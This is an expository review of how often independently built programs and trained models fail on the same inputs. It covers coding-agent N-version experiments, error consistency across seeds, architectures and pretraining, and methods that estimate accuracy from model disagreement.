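Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are language models equipped with software that lets them write, run and correct code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which produced one program. Of these, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million random inputs. (The paper states that 24 of the original 27 programs had failures, but Knight and Leveson's table shows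 21.)

Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.2). Using different programming languages did little to make programs fail on different inputs. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle. Some programs built with a Gemini model also failed in borderline angle comparisons, much as the students' programs had four decades earlier.

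Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They considered this strong evidence that the technique is useful.

One program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the mean of 387 failures per program; the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting works well against mistakes that only one program makes, and no group of three failed more than 419 times. But it can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times in a million inputs instead of 131.

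### Twelve language models, 224 problems

A single specification could be unusual, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected if they failed independently. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, this rose to 71.8%.

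The comparison treats all tests within a group as equally difficult, so some of the excess joint failures must come from certain tests being harder. This weakens it as evidence that models copy one another's reasoning, but hardly affects its use in predicting what redundancy will achieve, since hard tests cause joint failures whether or not the models copy one another.

Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. With three programs, the share was 43%. When one model wrote all the programs, the shares fell to 24% for five programs and 27% for three. Mixing languages helped a little and changing the prompt made almost no difference, so using different models was by far the most useful source of diversity.

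Even so, no combination was more reliable than the best single model. The strongest pair reached 0.97, while one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone. The study didn't include the largest models available, so its exact percentages may not hold for them.

The researchers also read about 650 of the partly correct programs. For one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure, yet most made the same conceptual mistake of using overall features of a grid, such as its dimensions, when the answer depended on how its contents were arranged. The reasoning behind programs that fail on different tests may therefore be less independent than their results suggest.

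### Why error rates can't simply be multiplied

Redundancy removed some failures in all of these experiments. Knight and Leveson report that groups of three programs had an average failure rate of 0.004%, compared with 0.07% for single programs. This is a reduction by a factor of about 17, even though the programs' failures were strongly dependent. Multiplying the programs' failure rates, as if they were independent, would have predicted a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

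Wrongly assuming that failures are independent is most dangerous where people need extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three programs that each fail once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, two or more programs fail together about three times in a trillion. If they are not, the individual rates guarantee only that two or more fail together at most 1.5 times in a million, which is a weaker guarantee than one program gives alone.

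Testing can't settle how often very reliable programs fail together. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once per 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were a thousand times higher, once in ten million hours, engineers who tested the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure, and might conclude that the programs were independent.

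Using diverse programs can still be sensible without relying on the product of their failure probabilities. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the Airbus A320 family used diverse flight software as an additional protection, but its safety certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

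## What makes two trained networks err differently?

Networks from one training program share a difficulty function, so their errors overlap more than they would by chance. Developers can try to reduce the overlap by changing the program. Roughly from the smallest change to the largest, they can vary the random seed, the training examples, the architecture, the objective (the quantity that training optimizes) and the pretraining data (the large, general collection used for a first round of training).

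Comparing these changes requires a measure that allows for accuracy, since two accurate models will both be right on most inputs whatever else they have in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted one from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between people who rate the same items:

κ = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

Two models match on an input if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, models with error rates p₁ and p₂ would match at a rate of (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂. Error consistency, κ, compares the observed match rate with this expected rate. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for models that are wrong on exactly the same inputs. If the two error rates are equal, κ equals the error correlation ρ. Neither measure shows whether the models give the same wrong answer.

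### The random seed

A network's loss, which measures its error on the training examples, is like the height of a landscape where each position is one setting of the weights. Training moves the network downhill, and different starting points lead to different valleys.

Networks in different valleys might still compute the same function with different weights. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested this by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from several random starts. The final weights of any two networks were nearly at right angles, as unrelated as two random lists of numbers. Their predictions also differed much more than those of two snapshots from a single run. Fort and colleagues also found curved paths between two solutions along which accuracy stayed nearly constant while the predictions changed, so equally accurate networks can compute different functions.

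Switching off random units in one trained network, or adding noise to its weights, takes less compute than training another network. These changes could move the weights a long way, but the predictions stayed similar. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still gives this explanation of why ensembles that differ only in their seeds work.

It is less clear which part of the seed matters. Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights had more effect than the order of the data, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* cites a study that found the opposite. Its own replication suggests instead that training is extremely sensitive to any change. Flipping a single bit of the starting weights can produce as much variation as a new seed, although this depends on how long training lasts.

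Networks that learn different functions can still share most of their errors. *On the Variance* says that networks make "approximately independent errors", but it means that a network's errors on different images are nearly independent, not that different networks' errors are. Of 60,000 networks trained with one recipe, 36.2% classified one image correctly and 60.7% another. If the two results were independent, 21.97% would have got both right, and 21.83% did. This explains why a seed that happens to do well on one test set is no better on new images. It doesn't make a second network a good check on the first, because both are still more likely to get the same images wrong.

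The paper's figures imply how much two seeds' errors overlap. If errors are independent between images, the variance of the test error from run to run is the average of θ(1 − θ) divided by the number of images, where θ is the difficulty function. The predicted standard deviation was 0.145% on 10,000 images, so the average of θ(1 − θ) is 10,000 × 0.00145², or about 2.1%. This is the share of images that one network gets wrong and another gets right. Since the average network is wrong on 5.58% of images, two networks are both wrong on about 3.5%, compared with 0.3% if their errors were independent. That makes κ about 0.60. A second seed gets right only about 38% of the images that the first gets wrong.

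### The training examples

Training each network on its own random sample of the data, called bagging, can change its answers on unusual inputs, because the only similar training example may be missing from one of the samples. But random samples from one source contain the same general patterns, so the networks learn much the same rules from less data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) cites a later study in which bagging did not seem to beat a single network trained on all the data.

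Changing how the program presents the examples can have more effect. Most image classifiers train with data augmentation, which adds randomly flipped, shifted or partly masked copies of each picture. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* compared removing augmentation with removing 80% of the training data. Either change reduced the average accuracy of single networks to about 87.5%. A large ensemble reached 91.2% without augmentation but only 89.8% with less data, so the networks trained without augmentation made more varied mistakes. Augmentation therefore makes single networks more accurate but also makes their mistakes more similar.

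### The architecture

A network's architecture makes some patterns easier to learn than others. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate. One might expect networks with different architectures to differ in their errors much more than networks that differ only in their random seed.

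*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It found that the similarity of the models partly explained why years of testing on the same images had not led researchers to overfit to them. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. This level of agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.6. All 66 models were wrong on 4.7% of the 50,000 test images. Their average error rate was 24.4%, so if their errors had been independent, they would almost certainly never have all been wrong on the same image.

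Greater accuracy did not seem to reduce the overlap. Mania and colleagues also took 20 random designs from an automatic search for CIFAR-10 architectures. These were 96.8% accurate on average, and two of them matched on 97.5% of images. With independent errors, they would have matched on 93.8%, so κ is again about 0.6.

Geirhos and colleagues found high error consistency among 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On pictures reduced to line drawings, the most consistent pair had a κ of 0.793, even though the two networks came from different families and had 18 and 121 layers. The exact value is uncertain because there were only 160 drawings. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines this problem.

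### The objective and the pretraining data

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured all these changes on the same scale. They compared 82 models with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels. Their main comparison includes only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that differences in accuracy could not explain the results. The table shows some of these models. The last two columns follow from the published accuracies and the share of images that exactly one model gets right.

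| What differs from the ResNet-50 | Second model | Exactly one model right | κ | ResNet-50's errors that the second model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 0.77 | 18% |
| Architecture | EfficientNet-B0 | 11.4% | 0.68 | 25% |
| Architecture | ViT-B/16 | 14.7% | 0.60 | 27% |
| Objective | SimCLR | 12.8% | 0.65 | 26% |
| Architecture, more labelled data | ViT-S/16 | 12.5% | 0.65 | 30% |
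| Objective and data | CLIP-S | 16.9% | 0.54 | 34% |
| Objective and data | ALIGN | 23.0% | 0.37 | 47% |

SimCLR first trains without labels, learning to produce similar outputs for altered copies of one picture and different outputs for different pictures. This changed which errors it made about as much as a new architecture would. Pretraining ViT-S/16 on a larger labelled version of ImageNet made no greater difference. The overlap in errors fell much further with CLIP and ALIGN, which learn to match pictures from the web with their captions. CLIP and ALIGN change both the objective and the data, so it isn't clear from this comparison which matters more.

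CLIP-S did better on human-made objects, and the ResNet-50 did better on nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect this difference reflects how the data was collected. Averaging the ResNet-50 with ALIGN raised accuracy from about 76% to 83.4%, while averaging it with a second ResNet-50 trained from another seed gave only 77.3%. Even so, ALIGN also misclassified more than half of the images that the ResNet-50 got wrong.

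Retraining from scratch with a new seed is expensive for the large multimodal models of 2026, which handle both pictures and text, so people are more likely to run the same model twice. This varies only the random sampling used to produce an answer, which is a smaller change than a new seed, so the errors overlap more. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, on following coloured paths through a picture. Between repeat runs, κ ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. Each answer was a sequence of eight colours, so many different wrong answers were possible, yet 42% to 74% of joint failures produced the same wrong sequence, and comparing repeat runs would have missed all of these errors.

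*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found much the same for models that click on items on a screen, where a second call to the same model repeated 64% to 83% of the errors. A different model was only a slightly better check. In one test, which let the models zoom in first, using a different model instead of a second call reduced the share of missed errors by at most 1.5 percentage points when both checks accepted the same number of answers.

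### Why so much overlap remains

Mania and colleagues left open why the models were so similar. The main reason is probably that training favours simple features that predict the labels, and these are the same for every network that learns from similar data. Suppose nearly all the training photographs of cows show grass and nearly all those of camels show sand. The background colour is easier to learn than the animal's shape, and it predicts the label almost as well. Networks with different seeds or architectures are therefore all likely to rely on it, and they may all label a cow on a beach as a camel. A new seed can't remove the misleading pattern, because the pattern is in the data. A network trained on photographs collected differently may not have learned it.

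Research has found that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, whereas people mostly go by shape. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Any network that follows the texture will answer "elephant", so two such networks will agree on the wrong answer. On 1,280 of these pictures, a ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, but only 0.068 with people. People had a κ of 0.331 with one another. Comparing a network's answers with a person's would therefore expose many errors here that a comparison with a second network would not.

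Newer models' errors also differ from people's. *LAION-C* (2025) used images with unfamiliar kinds of distortion to test models trained on web-scale data, and found κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between the models' answers and people's. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) also used distorted images and found that people's errors were more consistent with other people's than with those of almost any model.

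If a stable feature causes a shared error, the error should survive small changes to the picture. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) provides some evidence of this from altered versions of pictures that a model had got wrong. In one of two settings, the model kept its wrong answer 61% of the time when at least three quarters of models from other families had given the same wrong answer, and 27% when at most a quarter had. In the other setting, the figures were 19% and 6%. The study did not control for the models' confidence, and some of the labels may be wrong.

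Wrong labels and unclear images can also lead networks to make the same errors. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 skin images that every model misclassified, when chance would have produced at most three. The researchers asked dermatologists to assess the difficult cases, and the paper's subtitle attributes the errors to "intrinsic ambiguity" in the images. If an image doesn't contain enough information to identify the disease, making the networks more diverse won't help.

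### Rewarding networks for differing

Instead of hoping that networks will turn out different, one can train them together and reward them for disagreeing. A general form of this objective is

training loss = average member loss − β × diversity

where diversity is the average member's loss minus the ensemble's loss. For squared error, this is the variance of the members' predictions. Setting β to 0 trains every member separately. Setting it to 1 minimises the loss of the ensemble's averaged prediction, which is called joint training and seems the natural choice, since people use the average in the end.

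*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested this objective and three similar ones on 574 ensembles. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks but worsened 61% of the ensembles of large networks. On ImageNet, the accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks fell from 71.5% with β = 0 to 71.1% with β = 0.5 and 70.2% with β = 0.9. Discouraging diversity in large networks was usually harmless.

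This is because large classifiers are already confident and right on most inputs. If every member gives the correct class a probability of 99%, there is almost no room to go higher, so the members can differ more only if at least one becomes less confident in the right answer. Small networks make more mistakes and give more doubtful answers, which diversity can improve. Networks that predict numbers don't have this ceiling, since one can guess too high and another too low. Abe and colleagues found that even large networks of this kind could benefit from diversity.

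The reward also can't apply only to mistakes, because a training method that made networks differ only where they would otherwise be wrong on new inputs would already be a perfect error detector. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which the members had become most diverse. Using disagreement to flag mistakes would therefore produce many more false alarms.

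Joint training also did worse than separate training for all eight architectures that Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) tested on ImageNet in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*. The accuracy of five ResNet-18 networks was 68.1% with separate training and 62.7% with joint training, and that of five SqueezeNets was 56.3% and 42.7%, respectively.

In "learner collusion", the members' outputs shift in opposite directions and the shifts cancel in the average. Suppose the correct value is 10 and two members both predict 10. If one moves up to 15 and the other down to 5, the average is still 10, but the diversity rises from 0 to 25. The members' average loss also rises by 25, so with β = 1 the training loss is unchanged and doesn't discourage the shift. Jeffares and colleagues prove that with β above 1 the training loss has no lower limit, because increasing the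 diversity can always reduce it further.

They looked for this effect in networks that predict numbers from four tables of data. As β approached 1, diversity rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's own error. Much of this diversity was artificial, because some members consistently predicted too high and others too low. Subtracting these constant offsets typically removed around half of the diversity without changing the ensemble's predictions. Deleting a few members also hurt accuracy far more than in ensembles whose members were trained separately, because the remaining errors no longer cancelled. A constant offset is the same whether the ensemble is right or wrong, so this disagreement doesn't help locate errors.

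Forcing diversity is therefore most likely to reduce accuracy when the members are large, confident classifiers, and accuracy can drop severely when β is close to 1. Both papers test rewards for differing on the training data, which is different from training networks to differ on unlabelled new data.

Combining different architectures avoids this drawback, but the members' accuracy still matters more. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles from networks they had trained or collected. Mixing architectures helped slightly when the members were equally accurate, but the best ensembles consisted of the most accurate networks, which gave very similar predictions. The large gain that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues saw with ALIGN came from combining models of similar accuracy. When they averaged the ResNet-50 with a model that was 90.2% accurate, the ensemble was only 89.0% accurate.

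Someone who only wants a warning can keep the better model's answer instead of averaging the two models' answers, and use the weaker model as a check. The weaker model's mistakes then cause false alarms but don't make the final answer worse.

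## Does the rate of disagreement equal the rate of error?

Networks that differ only in their seed share many of their errors, so they are poor checks on one another. The overlap is less of a problem when estimating how often a network is wrong. In experiments, the disagreement rate between two networks with the same error rate ε is often close to ε, although in principle it can be anywhere from 0 to 2ε.

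### How close the match is

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, split a training set at random into two parts, trained a classifier on each part in the same way, and compared their answers on new inputs. The two classifiers agreed with each other about as often as each was right. These rates matched well for image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and for decision trees on 92 other tasks, even when error rates were high.

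To see why this is odd, take two classifiers that are each right half the time on a ten-class problem. They would agree on only 28% of inputs if their errors were independent and evenly spread over the wrong classes, and on nearly all inputs if they had learned nearly the same function. Nakkiran and Bansal found that they agree on about half.

Jiang and colleagues found much the same for networks trained on identical data. They trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers cropped from photographs), and varied settings such as width, depth and batch size from pair to pair to see whether disagreement changed with small changes in error. The error rate was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate when the two networks had trained on different data, and 1 to 1.3 times when they had trained on the same data. The table gives averages over 100 networks,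 each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

| What differed between the networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Networks trained on the same data agree slightly too often, so their disagreement rate underestimates their error rate, here by about a tenth. Training on the same data is still more practical, because every network can use all the labelled examples.

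Disagreement also tracked differences in error across settings, with an R² (the share of variation that a straight line accounts for) generally above 0.85. Part of this correlation came from the large difference between networks trained with and without data augmentation. Within each group, R² was around 0.7.

### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Nakkiran and Bansal found that on many inputs, networks disagree more often than they are wrong, while on many others the reverse is true. These differences roughly cancel in the average. This excludes a simpler explanation, in which every network gets the easy inputs right and picks a random class on the rest. A random guess matches another random guess as often as it matches the correct answer, so agreement would equal accuracy on each input.

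Jiang and colleagues proved that the rates of disagreement and error are equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated. Here, the ensemble's confidence in an answer is the share of training runs that give it. On pictures that 80% of runs label "cat" and 20% label "dog", two random runs disagree with a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, whatever the correct answers are.

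If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these pictures show cats. A random run is wrong about 20% of the time on the cats and 80% of the time on the dogs, so its expected error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, the same as the disagreement rate. For a group on which a share q of runs predict "cat", the disagreement and error rates are both 2q(1 − q). Every picture belongs to one such group, so the two rates are also equal overall. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to more than two classes and call the result the generalization disagreement equality.

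The example also shows why the equality fails for individual inputs. The disagreement rate is 32% on both the cats and the dogs, but the error rate is 20% on the cats and 80% on the dogs.

On pictures from a new source, the runs might still split 80 to 20 when only half of the pictures show cats. The error rate would then rise to 50%, while the disagreement rate would stay at 32%. If all the pictures showed cats, the error rate would be 20%, and the same disagreement rate would overestimate it.

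Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a shorter proof that makes the result look less mysterious. The proof uses the second run's answer in place of the correct label, so the disagreement rate is the error rate the ensemble would have if correct answers occurred as often as its confidence implies. If that confidence is accurate, the disagreement rate accurately predicts the error rate. The argument also works for two answers sampled from one network's output probabilities, so it doesn't require separate networks. Jiang and colleagues point out that someone with a calibrated ensemble could estimate its accuracy just by averaging its confidence.

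Real ensembles are only roughly calibrated, so Jiang and colleagues define a calibration error, pooled over all classes, and prove that the gap between the expected disagreement and error rates can't exceed it. For the networks in the table, this limit was three to four times the actual gap. The theorem also concerns the average over many runs, but people may have only two networks. A single pair usually gave a good estimate because the rates varied little from pair to pair, which the theorem doesn't explain.

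### What the equality implies for finding errors

On questions with two possible answers, the average error rate of two models is half their disagreement rate plus the rate at which both are wrong. If the disagreement rate equals the average error rate ε, both models must be wrong on ε/2 of inputs. Half of the models' errors are then shared, and comparing their answers can reveal only the other half, however accurate the models are. With ε = 10%, the models agree on 90% of inputs and are both wrong on 5.6% of those.

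The comparison works somewhat better when there are more than two possible answers. As in the opening example of 100 inputs, the disagreement rate equals the first model's error rate when false agreements are as common as inputs on which only the second model is wrong. If the two models also have the same error rate, false agreements are at most half of each model's errors, so coverage is at least 50%.

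The CIFAR-10 networks with an average error rate of 5.58% give a more realistic figure. On about 2.1% of all images, the first network was wrong and a second, trained with a different seed, was right. If the disagreement rate equals the error rate for these networks, they also give the same wrong answer on about 2.1% of images, and coverage, the share of errors that disagreement detects, is about 62%. Disagreement can thus estimate the error rate very well while missing more than a third of the errors.

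### The objection that the argument is circular

The proof depends on a condition that no one can check without labels. To find out whether 80% of the pictures in a group show cats, someone has to label them, and anyone with labels can count the errors directly. Kirsch and Gal therefore call the approach circular. The alternative is to assume that an ensemble calibrated on one dataset will stay calibrated on another, and they tested this assumption.

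They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet images of the same ten classes. They measured the calibration error first on the inputs where the networks agreed most, then repeatedly as they added inputs with more disagreement. The calibration error grew on both datasets and was larger overall on CINIC-10. Calibration worsened in the same way on ImageNet and on PACS, a collection of images in four styles. So calibration is least reliable when the networks disagree a lot, which is when an estimate of the error matters most.

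However, the actual gap between disagreement and error levelled off in the same experiment, and the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal accept that this regularity is real, but they argue that calibration doesn't explain it well and that nobody should treat the theorem as a guarantee on new data.

Jiang and colleagues added a caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a preprint of the critique. They acknowledge that checking whether an ensemble is calibrated requires labelled test data, which the method is meant to avoid. They think calibration is a fair assumption for inputs from the same source as the training data. That seems reasonable, but developers can usually measure the error rate on such inputs by setting some labelled examples aside. The estimate would be most valuable for inputs from a new source.

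Their own results for new sources are mixed. They trained networks on one PACS style (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on all four. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Someone with only the disagreement rates could not have identified these three exceptions.

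### Estimating accuracy on a new source

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) describe a method that doesn't need calibration and comes with a partial check. It builds on an earlier finding that plotting many networks' accuracy on the original source against their accuracy on a new source often gives points close to a straight line. Knowing the line lets you convert one accuracy into the other, but drawing it requires labels from the new source. Baek and colleagues found that, for neural networks, the rates at which pairs agree often lie close to the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

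The simplest version of the method has five steps:

1. Collect several networks, a labelled test set from the original source and unlabelled inputs from the new source.
2. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the original inputs and on the new ones.
3. Convert these rates to the probit scale, on which 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1, as on a standard bell curve. Then fit a line: new agreement = a × original agreement + b.
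4. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, the estimate is unreliable.
5. Put each network's original accuracy, also on the probit scale, through the same formula and convert the result back to a percentage.

One test used ImageNetV2, a newer collection of photographs whose makers tried to repeat the way ImageNet was collected. The agreement line had a = 0.972 and b = −0.274. For a network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, that line gives an estimated accuracy of 66.0% on ImageNetV2. The line fitted to the networks' actual accuracies gives 64.0%.

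A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new inputs. For every pair, it subtracts the networks' agreement on the original source from their average accuracy there, multiplies the difference by a, and adds their agreement on the new source. The result estimates the pair's average accuracy on the new source, again on the probit scale. With at least three networks, these equations are enough to estimate each network's accuracy.

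Both versions can work even when networks agree more often than they are right, provided that the relationship between agreement and accuracy carries over to the new source. On eight changes of source where the points lay close to a line, ALine-D's average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points, while using the agreement rate as the accuracy estimate gave errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points.

The check in step 4 worked on two harder datasets, Camelyon17 (tissue images from different hospitals) and iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras in different places). A line fitted the agreement rates badly on both (R² of 0.23 and 0.42), which would have warned a user. ALine-D was off by about 5 points on each. A leading method based on the networks' confidence was off by about 12 points and gave no such warning.

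Baek and colleagues also applied the method to snapshots from a single training run, so using it doesn't require training hundreds of networks. The estimates from these snapshots were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2.

The main weakness is that agreement can follow a straight line that differs from the accuracy line. For several other types of classifier, Baek and colleagues found that the two lines could have different slopes or intercepts. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) shows mathematically that the lines for disagreement and error can have different intercepts in a simplified kind of network. Step 4 would not detect this difference, so the method relies on a pattern that people have observed in many networks but have not proved for new ones.

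### Fine-tuned models can agree too much

Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks trained from scratch, or nearly so, for many passes through the data. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data, and fine-tune it briefly for a task. Copies fine-tuned from the same model may barely differ.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making the copies differ. Each copy can get a new random output head (the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into answers), see the examples in a different order, or train on a different random tenth of the examples. Only random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. Copies made in the other two ways agreed almost as often on new sources as on the original one, even though their accuracy had fallen,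 so their agreement didn't reflect much of the loss. The table shows ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score.

| Test | Random heads | Different order | Different examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted CIFAR-10 pictures | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

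This reverses the usual ranking for inputs from the original source, where training on different data brings disagreement closest to error. The contrast was strongest when only the head was trained, as in the picture test, and weaker when fine-tuning changed all the weights.

Combining different foundation models also worked for language tasks. Copies of Llama, GPT and OPT models fell on one accuracy line, and their agreement followed the same line. With such a mixed ensemble, ALine-D's error in predicting accuracy on the Amazon questions was 3.6%, compared with 26.5% for using agreement directly. But the method could not reliably predict the accuracy of different pretrained models without fine-tuning, which is how many people now use them.

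### Where shared shortcuts defeat the estimate

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test that compares ten ways to predict accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets that differ from the training data. Its main measure is the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy, which is 1 if a method puts the models in the right order and negative if it tends to reverse the order.

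The agreement-based method had a rank correlation above 0.7, Yu and colleagues' threshold for an effective method, on 20 of the 29 datasets. This was the most of any method, although a confidence-based one passed the threshold on 19. The successes included artificially distorted CIFAR-10 pictures (0.99), ImageNetV2 (1.00 after rounding) and photographs of objects from unusual angles (0.97). But the correlation was only 0.20 on ImageNet-A, whose makers kept only pictures that a strong model of the time had misclassified. It was −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on a set of chest X-rays, so choosing a model by its predicted accuracy would have tended to yield a worse one.

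Three of the nine failures were on datasets that test a group that doesn't fit a misleading pattern in the training data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, most blond people in the training data are women. Networks learn to predict hair colour from a person's apparent sex, and they confidently misclassify blond men. As in the earlier example of cows and camels, they agree because they make the same mistake. Yu and colleagues also tested agreement separately on each class of PACS pictures, where no such pattern was involved, and the correlations stayed between 0.68 and 0.92. They conclude that misleading patterns are a key part of the failures.

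*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) likewise warns that the agreement method systematically overestimates accuracy when a misleading pattern of this kind is present. The estimate is therefore too optimistic just when the networks have learned the wrong rule.

Wrong labels in the training data can break the usual relationship between accuracy on the original and new sources. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour usually, but not always, indicated the digit. The relationship broke down when some training labels were wrong and the networks trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. It held when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the networks had fitted the errors.

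### Language models without an answer key

Several papers from 2026 use agreement between different language models to judge how well they handle a task. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three models guessed people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The models were more accurate in the settings where they agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This suggests that researchers could use agreement to check whether a task is feasible before paying people to label a sample. However, the correlation doesn't show what accuracy a given agreement rate implies, and it is based on only eight settings.

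*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) compared how often models matched the consensus with how often they were correct. Four models, each in two modes, read the direction of symbols on eye-test charts, and the paper scored them against the most common answer as if it were the answer key. One GPT mode matched the consensus on 97.2% of symbols and was correct on 97.0%. A Gemini mode matched on 44.2% and was correct on 43.0%. The consensus was a good substitute for the answer key only because it was usually correct. The models also shared a tendency to answer "right", which made the consensus correct on a chart where every symbol pointed right. If every symbol pointed left, the same tendency would lower the consensus-based scores of models that read the chart correctly.

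Other methods estimate each model's error rate from the pattern of agreements, usually by assuming that errors are independent. If a model scores +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one on two-answer questions, its average score is 1 − 2p, where p is its error rate. The product of two models' scores is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so averaging it requires no labels. If errors are independent, that average equals (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂). Three models give three such equations, one for each pair, which is enough to solve for the three error rates if each model is right more often than not.

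The equations give the correct error rate if the models' errors are independent and a wrong one if they aren't. In the earlier example, models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs with ρ = 0.5 disagree on 9% of inputs, as often as independent models that are each wrong on 4.7%, so the equations give 4.7% in both cases. Using the 9% disagreement rate as the error rate would be close if the true figure is 10% but far too high if it is 4.7%.

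Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, estimate reliability for a different purpose, to weight each model's answer in a vote. Their method alternates between estimating the correct answers from the models' current reliabilities and estimating the reliabilities from those answers. With nine small language models and 1,560 questions, it performed about as well as weights fitted to known correct answers. Weighting votes requires less accurate reliability estimates than estimating error rates does, because a weighted vote can work well even if the method overestimates every model's reliability, as long as better models get more weight.

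Gorbett and colleagues take a more cautious approach, computing a lower bound on the errors that models share. They give two models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both claims, they have made the same error. An observer can count these cases without knowing which claims are true or assuming that the models err independently. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The observer can then conclude that the false-agreement rate is at least 6%, while the true rate is 10%.

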